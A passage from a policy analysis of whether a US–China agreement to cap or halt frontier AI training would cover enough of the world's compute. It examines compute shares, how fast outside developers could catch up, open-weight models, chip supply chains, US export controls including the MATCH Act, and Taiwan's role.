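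MacCarthy and Schonander disagree with people who hope for more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks to lead to agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and, modestly, American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests the governments define red lines for activities such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come up eventually, but only after the two sides rebuild some trust.

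A narrow agenda makes the talks easier to start but limits what they can achieve. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the aim of the planned talks was to ensure that non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models", as Semafor reported. Comparing safeguards may make open-weight models harder to misuse, but it cannot stop criminals from obtaining them. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves describe the security of open models as an unsolved technical problem.

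### Washington's preference and Beijing's

Officials in Washington favour a bilateral approach, according to The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), which appeared shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing that May. The article mentions the two countries' dominance in frontier computing power and concludes that they are "the only ones with real regulatory clout". This is an overstatement, because it overlooks chokepoint states such as the Netherlands. Another reason the officials favour dealing with China directly is that they see its open-weight models as a particular source of risk.

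China has called for an arrangement that includes more countries. The Economist reports that soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, China began to push for international cooperation on AI and a new United Nations body. Chinese diplomats have raised the idea of pausing AI development and argued for global standards to keep humans in control. Their plan calls on the West to share AI equipment with poor countries. China has also proposed a "world AI cooperative organization", which MacCarthy and Schonander would keep separate from the bilateral talks.

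A UN body would give a voice to countries that a two-member council would leave out. It might also suit China, because many of its member governments would want the West to share its equipment. American critics distrust China's motives. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing likes international AI arms control because it plans to gain an advantage by cheating. Ryan Fedasiuk, another former Biden official, suggests in The Economist that China's talk of AI safety is a performance to make the Americans look bad.

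China could have a more defensive reason to be wary of a deal with the United States. The article cites Tong Zhao, an arms-control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, who says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. They remember the "unequal treaties" China signed in the 19th century, and officials worry that a deal could lock the country into second place. The MIRI draft might ease this worry by giving China the same veto as the United States, but the draft's training limits would apply while American companies were still ahead.

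Although China prefers to work through the UN, it has agreed to talk to the United States, and Chinese scholars have argued for such talks. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) called AI one of the few areas in which the two countries can still cooperate meaningfully. An article from CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposed that the dialogue begin with misuse by non-state actors, which is also the purpose Bessent gave. These are scholars' views, not official policy. They suggest that a modest dialogue has support in both capitals, but not that either government would accept a cap.

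Writers who emphasise the two powers often go from saying that a deal between them is necessary to suggesting that it would be enough. The New York Times' *The one danger that should unite the US and China* predicts that AI will empower criminals and terrorists unless the two countries agree on a "trust architecture" to keep every AI device safe. Even if their agreement is necessary, companies in other countries would also have to build this architecture into their devices. The table lists separately what the main proposals say, or clearly imply, about whether both powers are necessary and whether the two are sufficient.

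| Proposal | Aim | Members | Both necessary? | Two sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison | Prevent the most dangerous AI advances and uses | The two at first, then other countries with advanced AI, then a global order | Yes | Only for the first guidelines |
| Brundage and Werner | Guardrails that each side can verify, alongside competition | The two | Yes | Not claimed |
| Goldstein and Salib | A joint lab in place of a race | The two | Yes, for a joint lab | Yes, for a joint lab |
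| Scher and colleagues | Halt progress towards superintelligence | As many countries as possible, under a council that starts with the two | Yes | No, but a coalition they lead could bring in or suppress the rest |
| Knight and Singer | Share methods for testing and safeguards | The two, with help from countries such as Britain | Yes | Not claimed |
| Sheehan | Safer models in each country, and more knowledge of the other's precautions | The two, each acting for its own reasons | For the dialogue, but not for each country's own measures | Not claimed; may prove inadequate |
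| MacCarthy and Schonander | Exchange technical practices without negotiating limits | The two, perhaps others later | Yes, for the dialogue | Not claimed |
| Officials in Washington, according to The Economist | Reduce AI risks through bilateral talks | The two | Yes | Not stated |
| China's policy, according to The Economist | Global standards and shared equipment | Countries in a UN body | Not stated | No; it seeks a wider body |

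## How much of frontier AI the two countries hold

To meet the coverage condition, the United States and China would have to control everyone who can already do what their deal forbids. People usually argue that they would by citing the two countries' share of the world's AI compute, which some writers put at 90%, though the newest estimate is 82%. Neither share is enough to show whether the condition is met, because the world now has so many AI chips that a small percentage of them could train a frontier model.

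### Where the chips go

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18% elsewhere. The estimate is based on customs records. These give a fair idea of where chips go because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step in which a factory connects a finished chip to its memory and encloses it.

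The American share is rising. The United States accounted for 78% of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news service. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because export controls keep the best chips out and its companies rely on weaker ones.

Total data-centre capacity is a worse guide, because some of it is not suited to AI. The consultancy BCG put that capacity at the end of 2025 at more than 50 gigawatts in the United States and 31 in China. For AI computing power alone, BCG cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much as China.

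Customs records also miss smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways, from reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain and from the trade in smuggled chips inside China, and the two ranges overlapped substantially. The median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.) The median is about a third of all the compute in China. Smuggling does little to weaken the case that a two-country deal would cover frontier AI, because a chip recorded in Malaysia but located in China is still in a country that is party to the deal.

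### Whose chips they are

Many of the chips in a country belong to foreign companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* calculates China's share from the same ownership data but measures it in gigawatts of electricity, which gives about 11%. This share is higher presumably because Chinese chips use more power for the same work.

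*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that a state can normally regulate what happens on its own territory. A state can also act through its own companies when they run hardware abroad. If an American cloud company has a data centre in Malaysia, both Malaysia and the United States have some power over it. The United States and China together therefore probably have some power over more than 82% of the world's AI compute, though these estimates do not show how much more.

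A country can control the chips without controlling the models that run on them. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

### The 90% figure

The United States and China "house 90% of the world's frontier computing power", according to *The Economist*'s *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma*, which gives no source. The figure probably dates from early 2025. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and found 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, a total of 90%. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the same split for 2024.

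Pilz and colleagues estimated that their dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They thought the national shares were broadly representative, but coverage varied between companies and types of hardware. Chinese systems are especially hard to count. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because the data included only verified systems. Older figures also stay in use. In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) was still citing the American share from May 2025, which was almost three-quarters.

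Another 90% figure measures who operates data centres. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites University of Oxford research which found that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that organisations use for AI work but do not run themselves. Those data centres can be anywhere in the world, so the finding does not mean that the two countries house 90% of the computing power.

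| Source | What it measures | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | Known AI supercomputers by location, early 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Epoch AI, customs records | AI compute by destination, since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| Epoch AI, ownership | AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | Over 70% for five companies alone | Just over 5% | Under 25%, including other American owners |
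| Europe 2031 | Forecast of ownership in 2031 | About 69% | 15% | 16% |

### What the other 18% could do

Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, so the world total at the end of 2025 was around 20 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a slightly lower total of 17.1 million. If outsiders hold 18% of 20 million, they together have 3.6 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was using about 1.2 million at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers in the analysis, was using about 615,000. Even 1% of the world total would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, about as many chips as the leading AI supercomputer had in March 2025.

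Outsiders that pooled all their chips would have three times as much compute as Anthropic. If a deal has to work whatever outsiders do, the two countries might therefore fail to cover even today's frontier. Outsiders are very unlikely to pool all their chips, because the chips are spread over many countries, American companies own a lot of them, and most are already being used for other work. A more realistic test is whether a single outsider, or a few close partners, could assemble as much compute as a frontier developer and use it well.

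A country's share of compute includes many chips that are not used for frontier models. The five American developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world total, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes the same point about the leading companies.

China's record is better evidence that compute is only a rough proxy for capability. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, yet its best models are only months behind. This may be partly because algorithms matter so much. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude models. He also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers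 need it to find better algorithms. If he is right, a country with a large share of compute can probably advance the frontier, but one with a small share may still be able to follow.

Coverage also depends on where the two countries set the cap. Few outsiders could exceed a cap set at today's frontier, but 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Noetra's planned cluster of 27,500 chips in Japan could reach it in about ten hours, even if the chips were no faster than H100s. If only the two countries joined a deal with that limit, it would fail the coverage condition as soon as they signed it.

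### The developers in third place

Few developers outside the United States and China have tried to train models at the scale of those two countries. The writer Dror Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models Epoch AI lists as notable, and as of August 2026 the two countries accounted for nearly all of it. If public estimates for Claude are too high, as Kaplan says, the American share may be somewhat overstated.

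The French developer Mistral is one of the main candidates for third place. In late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, 15 months after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published a model of that size, Kimi K2. Size is a poor measure of ability, however. The American model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B does about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

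South Korea, which produced eight notable models in 2025, is another candidate. AI21 Labs in Israel and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates have also produced language models. The Gulf states' greater strength is money for data centres, and they spend some of it in the United States. The Emirati investment company MGX was among the leaders of Stargate, a $500 billion venture announced in 2025 to build AI infrastructure there.

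None of this evidence gives a lag in months. The most relevant published estimate is from Scher and colleagues, who think the next developer, which they do not name, would take a couple of years to catch up after a halt by both countries. It is reasonable to assume that the best developers in third countries are one to two years behind, but this is a judgement that could be wrong by a year in either direction.

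### How long a lead lasts

A halt fixes the position of the frontier, so the time an outsider needs to reach it depends on the outsider's lag and speed. Suppose the outsider is L months behind when the deal begins, meaning that it has now reached the level the leaders reached L months ago. At the leaders' old pace, it would cover the remaining distance in L months. At a fraction s of that pace, it takes

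T = L / s months.

A developer 12 months behind that moves at half the old pace therefore reaches the cap after 24 months.

| Lag when the halt begins | At the old pace | At half the old pace | At a quarter of the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

The formula fits both estimates in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, which is what the formula gives for a six-month lag at the old pace. Other estimates of the Chinese lag would change the answer only a little. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the lag at "several months or more", and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,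 warns that it could grow to nine months. These estimates are strong evidence that a halt needs China to take part.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by both countries could last a couple of years. An outside developer would take that long to catch up if it were 24 months behind and moving at the pace from before the halt, or 12 months behind and moving at half that pace. If the developer is close but slow, it could shorten the halt by speeding up, for example by buying many chips or hiring a group of researchers from an American company that can no longer train new models. If it is far behind and already moving at full speed, the halt is harder to shorten.

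An outsider might slow down once the leaders stopped, because there would be no newer models to learn from. Or it might speed up, because it would know the goal was achievable and which methods had worked. Reaching the cap is easier than going past it, because beyond the cap the outsider would have to make its own discoveries. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence. A halt that lasted only two years might therefore delay superintelligence by more than two.

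### When the same model takes less compute

Compute gives another way to estimate how long a halt would last. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability to about a sixth each year. At that rate, after two years an outsider could match the capped models with less than 3% of the compute the leaders had used. Scher and colleagues cite a lower estimate, a threefold improvement each year, which would leave the outsider needing 11% after two years.

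A thirty-sixth of all the compute that Anthropic used at the end of 2025 is about 33,000 H100-equivalents. Noetra's planned cluster is almost that large, and larger if its chips are faster than H100s. This comparison overstates the leaders' training compute, because it includes the chips that served Anthropic's customers. It also favors Noetra by leaving out the data and skill a developer needs to use its chips.

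The next table shows how long it would take before an outsider with a fixed amount of compute could train a model as good as the best one before the halt. The middle column assumes that algorithms improve half as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate, or by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

| Outsider's compute, as a share of what the best model took | Sixfold improvement a year | Half that speed | Threefold improvement a year |
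|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 months | 31 months | 25 months |
| 3% | 23 months | 47 months | 38 months |
| 1% | 31 months | 62 months | 50 months |

These times should not be combined with those from the catch-up formula, because the pace that s measures already includes gains from better algorithms. The two methods estimate the same thing separately, and they give similar answers for a developer with a few per cent of the leaders' compute, which is some reason to take the estimate of a couple of years seriously. Neither method accounts for outsiders acquiring more chips, which would shorten every time in the table.

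The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving during the halt, which depends on what the halt forbids. If American and Chinese companies may not train large models but may still do research, they will probably keep finding more efficient methods. Some of these will reach outsiders through publications and people who change jobs, which would weaken the halt. If the members also stop research, as the draft treaty requires, improvements would have to come from outsiders, who have much less compute for experiments. On Kaplan's account of how much research depends on compute, progress would slow down, perhaps a lot. It would probably not stop, because outsiders could still use existing models to help with the research.

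The sixfold annual rate of algorithmic progress is also an average over a period when the leading companies were spending heavily, and nobody has observed what happens to it when they stop. If progress were half as fast, a developer with 1% of the leaders' compute would need more than five years to catch up instead of two and a half. This uncertainty therefore matters more than whether the two countries have 82% or 90% of the chips.

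### What outsiders can already download

The estimates so far assume that an outsider must train its own model from scratch. Published weights remove much of that work. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best closed models on sale, so a company that can only build models two years behind the frontier may be able to run one that is just a few months behind.

A developer can run a model using its weights, but may have to repeat the expensive pre-training to go far beyond the original, because the weights do not include the training data or a full account of the methods. A rival's weights are still useful for more modest improvements. BCG reports that Chinese companies build directly on each other's weights and designs, and considers this one reason China has so many capable developers. French or South Korean companies could do the same with Chinese models.

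The catch-up formula shows how much time the head start could save. Suppose the best published model is six months behind the frontier, counting models that companies have not released. A developer that improved it at half the old pace would reach the cap in a year. Starting from its own model, two years behind, the same developer would need four years at that pace. The three-year saving is the most the head start could provide in this example, because the calculation assumes that the developer can improve someone else's model as easily as its own.

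The two governments can't keep dangerous capabilities in existing open models from criminals, because the weights are already published. They could still stop their own companies from publishing the next generation. Beijing's part would matter most, because Chinese companies publish most of their models while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. However, Mistral could go on publishing, and a developer in Paris or Seoul that had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro before the deal could continue to train it.

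## Whether chip-supplying allies must be members

If Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap, a developer in Paris that went on training a downloaded model would eventually need more chips. France does not make suitable ones, so they would come from a supply chain that runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. In the invented example with five states, A and B did not need the supplier, S, as a member if A could forbid S to export. The United States claims a similar power over its allies' companies. Whether the allied governments must join the deal depends largely on how well that power works.

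### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, using mostly American design software, and pays other companies to make them. The main manufacturer is TSMC in Taiwan, which prints the designs onto silicon wafers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) put TSMC's share of advanced AI chips at 90% and named only two major competitors, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

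TSMC prints its finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet machines from ASML, which relies on two German companies, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. Many other machines add, coat and etch layers of material on each wafer. Japan's Tokyo Electron and several American companies are leading makers of these machines, and other Japanese companies supply wafers and light-sensitive chemicals.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. This memory holds a model's weights while the model trains or runs. The speed at which data moves between memory and processor typically determines how large a model can be and how fast it can answer, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes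 most of the rest. Memory of all kinds is scarce. Prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and forecasters expected data centres to take 70% of the year's supply. Factories, mostly in Taiwan, package the processor and memory together in the last step before the chips go into servers.

The table shows which governments could close each step to outsiders if they acted together. It leaves out Chinese companies, which a deal would bind through Beijing.

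| Step | Leading companies | Governments that could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Mostly American | United States |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, supplied by Zeiss and Trumpf | The Netherlands, or Germany |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Tokyo Electron and American companies | Japan and the United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States |
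| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States |
| Packaging | TSMC and others in Taiwan | Taiwan, for now |

Chip production stops if any step stops, so a coalition needs to include all the governments in only one row of the table. The United States is the only government in the design software row, but an outsider could keep using copies it already had.

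Some of these controls would also take effect faster than others. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC and Samsung could keep making chips for outsiders with the machines they already own. If the memory makers refused an order, the buyer would have no usable AI chips within months. Controlling lithography is therefore better for preventing a new chip industry from starting than for blocking a sale next year.

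Few other dangerous technologies have as few suppliers as AI chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the chips with civilian goods that nuclear suppliers control because those goods could help build a bomb. Each of those goods has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three.

### Plans that start with the suppliers

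O'Keefe and Belfield both build their plans on this concentration. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have the United States and its democratic allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with other countries, and keeping states outside the agreement from undercutting the rules. They would do the last mainly by denying those states chips and cloud computing. O'Keefe compares the arrangement to COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. He expects that allies may eventually want formal procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of more powerful members, which in practice means the United States.

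Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states that an international AI agency had found to be following its safety rules. They would first give each chip an identity number and record every transfer in a registry. Later they would add random audits and security features on the chips themselves. For example, a chip could answer a coded message, and the delay would show roughly how far away the chip was. Last, they would withhold chips from states that refused to take part. All the companies that matter are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so Belfield thinks the agreement needs the active participation of only those five.

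*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative proposal from the research organisation Forethought, would give supplier states the most formal power. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A coalition would build AGI jointly and ban its members from training frontier models outside the project. The founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

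The United States would have 52% of the votes and could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The four supplier states could therefore block a major decision if they voted together, even though all eight of America's partners would share only 15% of the votes. Leaders of every founding member would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres.

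Forethought gives these states seats because they have "hard power" over AI. They could threaten to withhold lithography machines from the United States, or to supply China instead. Forethought admits that such threats seem far-fetched today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought AGI was close. Its proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. They had to accept terms that gave the United States about 60% of the votes. Forethought thinks the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites, so the chipmaking states could probably bargain harder.

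All three plans start with the chip-supplying states. O'Keefe leaves China's membership open, Belfield thinks a group of American allies without China is more likely, and Forethought invites China to join later. They make a good case that nobody can ration chips without the cooperation of the states that make them, but a weaker case that those states need votes. Forethought's argument is mainly about what suppliers could demand, and a state can have enough leverage to demand a seat even if the coalition doesn't need it as a member.

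### How an American rule reaches a Dutch machine

Washington has a way to bind foreign companies without a treaty. It is the foreign direct product rule, a core part of American export control since the measures against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, as Hamamoto explains in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (2026). The rule has many versions. The ones that matter most for chipmaking equipment come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), issued by the office of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. A company abroad has to work through four tests:

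1. Does the product have an American origin in the rule's sense? It does if it comes directly from American technology or software, if the factory or its main equipment does, or if the product contains a part from such a factory.
2. Is it one of the listed types of equipment, and is it going to China or another listed destination, or to a company that Washington has specially marked on its trade blacklist?
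3. Does the seller know this, or have reason to know it?
4. Does an exemption apply? If not, the seller needs an American licence.

Suppose ASML assembles a machine in the Netherlands and sells it to a blacklisted chip factory in China. The machine meets the first test because it contains a control chip that a Taiwanese factory made with American equipment. In practice, nobody has to trace the chip, because the bureau found American tools so common in chip factories that it presumes every chip was made with at least one. The seller of a machine with even a single chip is therefore on notice that the rule may cover the whole machine.

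The rule has worked best on the chips themselves. Since October 2022, Washington has applied versions of it to advanced AI chips made abroad for China. TSMC cannot easily do without American equipment, so it has a strong reason to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added a rule meant to help chip factories and packaging companies follow the controls. The United States could thus give instructions to companies in Taiwan without an agreement with Taiwan's government. Smuggling continues, but Chinese companies still have to rely largely on weaker chips.

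### The Dutch and Japanese controls

The record with chipmaking equipment is different. In 2023 the United States persuaded Japan to restrict exports of important equipment after sales to China surged. Some Japanese officials and business leaders feared this would provoke Beijing and hurt companies with many Chinese customers, as Park recounts in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026). The Netherlands had never allowed ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to be exported to China, and in 2023 it also limited exports of some older deep ultraviolet machines. These print coarser patterns, but a factory can still use them to make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times. Both governments acted under their own laws and, according to CSIS, took many of their steps discreetly to avoid Chinese retaliation.

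The American rule of December 2024 extended to foreign equipment and could have overridden these arrangements, but it exempted companies in listed countries and in others with equivalent controls. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reported that Japan and the Netherlands received exemptions in exchange for controls they were expected to announce themselves. The rule therefore spared the two countries whose equipment mattered most. The threat of applying it may have helped secure the two governments' cooperation, which the United States treated as preferable to policing their companies itself.

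The United States has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since that month, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* Some members of Congress now want to give the allies a deadline.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allied supplier countries 150 days to adopt controls as strict as America's, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If an ally did not comply, Washington would have to claim jurisdiction over its equipment, either directly or by restricting its use of essential American parts. Washington would also have to ban the servicing of machines in advanced Chinese factories, including repairs and software updates. An ally could end these measures by passing matching rules, but they would return if it weakened those rules.

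The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on April 22 (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*). By July its supporters were trying to add it and two other measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thinks the MATCH Act is too broad and could be delayed until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

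The Dutch government has objected strongly. A foreign ministry spokesperson called measures that reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", and his foreign minister said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions, according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron then called for European solidarity with member states under economic pressure, Chen reported in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*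 (2026). The last three reports come from Chinese state outlets, which have an interest in a quarrel among Western allies, but European politicians made these remarks in public.

The quarrel is partly about money. According to CSIS, China provided 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025 and the United States roughly 16%. It is also about who bears China's retaliation. In September 2025 the United States announced a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The Dutch government then took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda facilities in Mexico.

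ASML would probably still obey an American order, under protest, because it needs American parts. Over several years, though, it could redesign its machines to avoid those parts, and the rule would no longer bind it. CSIS also doubts that the bureau still has enough experienced staff to negotiate new controls with allies. Washington can probably bind the suppliers for a year or two against their governments' wishes, but it is much less clear that it could do so for the decades a halt might last.

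### Denying China and withholding from everyone else

American controls are mainly meant to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. The MATCH Act lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as "countries of concern" and allows some others to be added. These controls do not stop ASML from selling a machine to Japan or Nvidia from selling chips to a developer in France.

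A US–China deal would change the purpose of the controls. China would be a party, and under the MIRI draft treaty members could normally buy one another's chips. The United States might keep some restrictions for military reasons, but a deal that let ASML sell more to supervised Chinese factories would suit the Dutch better than current policy. It would also remove China's main reason to retaliate against a supplier. But suppliers might dislike a strict halt, because demand for new AI chips could fall everywhere.

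The two countries would still need to count new chips and withhold them from outsiders. But several of the outsiders most able to approach the frontier, including South Korea, France and Japan, are American allies that the present controls treat as trusted partners.

Washington has tried to ration chips worldwide only once, through the AI diffusion rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into tiers and gave trusted allies broader access. The Trump administration abandoned it. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment recommended keeping a tiered system but treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better. It warned that excessive control would cut American companies off from major foreign markets. A tiered system makes sense for preventing smuggling to China, but to protect a two-country cap, Washington would have to be strictest with the capable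 allies that such a system favours.

South Korea would be the hardest case because it is both a possible developer and a supplier, roles that the invented example gave to different states, C and S. A South Korean company could design an AI chip, have Samsung make it and buy the memory from SK Hynix, so the finished chip might never cross a border. American rules can cover a sale within a foreign country if the product has a qualifying American origin. But Washington would be forbidding South Korean companies to sell South Korean chips to one another in order to enforce an agreement that Seoul had not signed.

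Counting chips would be easier than withholding them. Belfield thinks a chip registry could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Five are American, and Washington could probably get TSMC to report by making reporting a condition of using American technology. The list omits Samsung and all the Chinese chipmakers. Beijing could supply the Chinese figures under a deal, but Samsung's would still be missing.

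Inspectors would also have to check the reports. An export rule can penalise a company for lying, but it doesn't give inspectors the right to enter a factory in Taiwan or South Korea and count wafers. They need permission from the local authorities to do that.

Controlling new chips also does nothing about the ones outsiders already own. During a halt the best models stay the same, so an old chip remains useful for training models that match them until it breaks. Belfield argues that stockpiles quickly lose their value because each new generation of chips is so much better, but this is true only while everyone is racing.

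### Taiwan

Taiwan controls so much chip fabrication and packaging that it could cut off outsiders faster than any other supplier. It is also the only supplier that could not sign a treaty with China as a state, because China claims the island. Beijing objects to Taiwan joining international bodies as a country. The United States sells Taiwan arms but has no formal diplomatic relations with it.

The plans treat Taiwan differently. Belfield counts it among his five essential participants, which is easier in a group that China would probably not join. Forethought leaves it out of the founding members to make Chinese participation more likely, but would let it apply later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympics. This compromise is awkward because Forethought lists priority access to TSMC's chips and an expansion of its factories among the project's benefits, but gives the government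 in Taipei no founding vote on what happens to them. Japan would have a founding vote, although its companies are less important for making AI chips.

Companies worth more than $1 trillion could also join Forethought's project in their own right, though without votes. If TSMC joined this way, it could accept duties in a contract that did not mention Taiwan's status. But TSMC could not promise what Taiwan's government would do. The legislature could pass a law that conflicted with the contract, and only Taiwanese officials could admit inspectors.

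A deal with just two members would be difficult even to word. A clause requiring each side to control the chips made "on its territory" would invite Beijing to claim authority over TSMC, which Washington could not accept. The deal could instead specify which goods each side must control. The United States might promise, for example, that chips made with American technology would go only to registered data centres. That would cover TSMC's output without saying whose territory it came from, and the United States could enforce it through the foreign direct product rule. China has spent years denouncing rules of this kind, but it might tolerate one that no longer singled it out.

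Beijing would then want to check that TSMC was obeying. Taipei would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials into its most valuable factories, and China might refuse to rely on American inspectors. The MIRI draft proposes international inspections modelled on the IAEA's inspections of Taiwan's nuclear facilities. This seems the most practical solution because inspectors from an international body have worked in Taiwan before. Their findings could be checked against customs records, which outside researchers already use to estimate where Taiwan's chips go, and against memory makers' records of how many stacks they have shipped. If TSMC reported packaging far fewer processors than that memory would serve, inspectors could question the discrepancy.

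Taiwan's consent matters even though it cannot sign the deal. A strict halt might reduce its sales and make it less valuable to the United States, and it would have no say in the terms. Its leaders could also fear that a bargain between Washington and Beijing about TSMC would lead to one about the island itself. They would probably cooperate because they depend on American protection, but they would have good reason to ask for guarantees first.

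### What China's own chips change

China is trying to end its dependence on all these suppliers. In December 2025 it told its chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic makers, but it is still far from self-sufficient. CSIS estimates that domestic production of lithography equipment meets only about 1% of China's needs, and Samsung and SK Hynix have received one-year waivers to keep importing foreign machines for their factories in China. Meituan's success in training a strong model on Chinese chips is consistent with this dependence, because Chinese chips can be made with Dutch machines.

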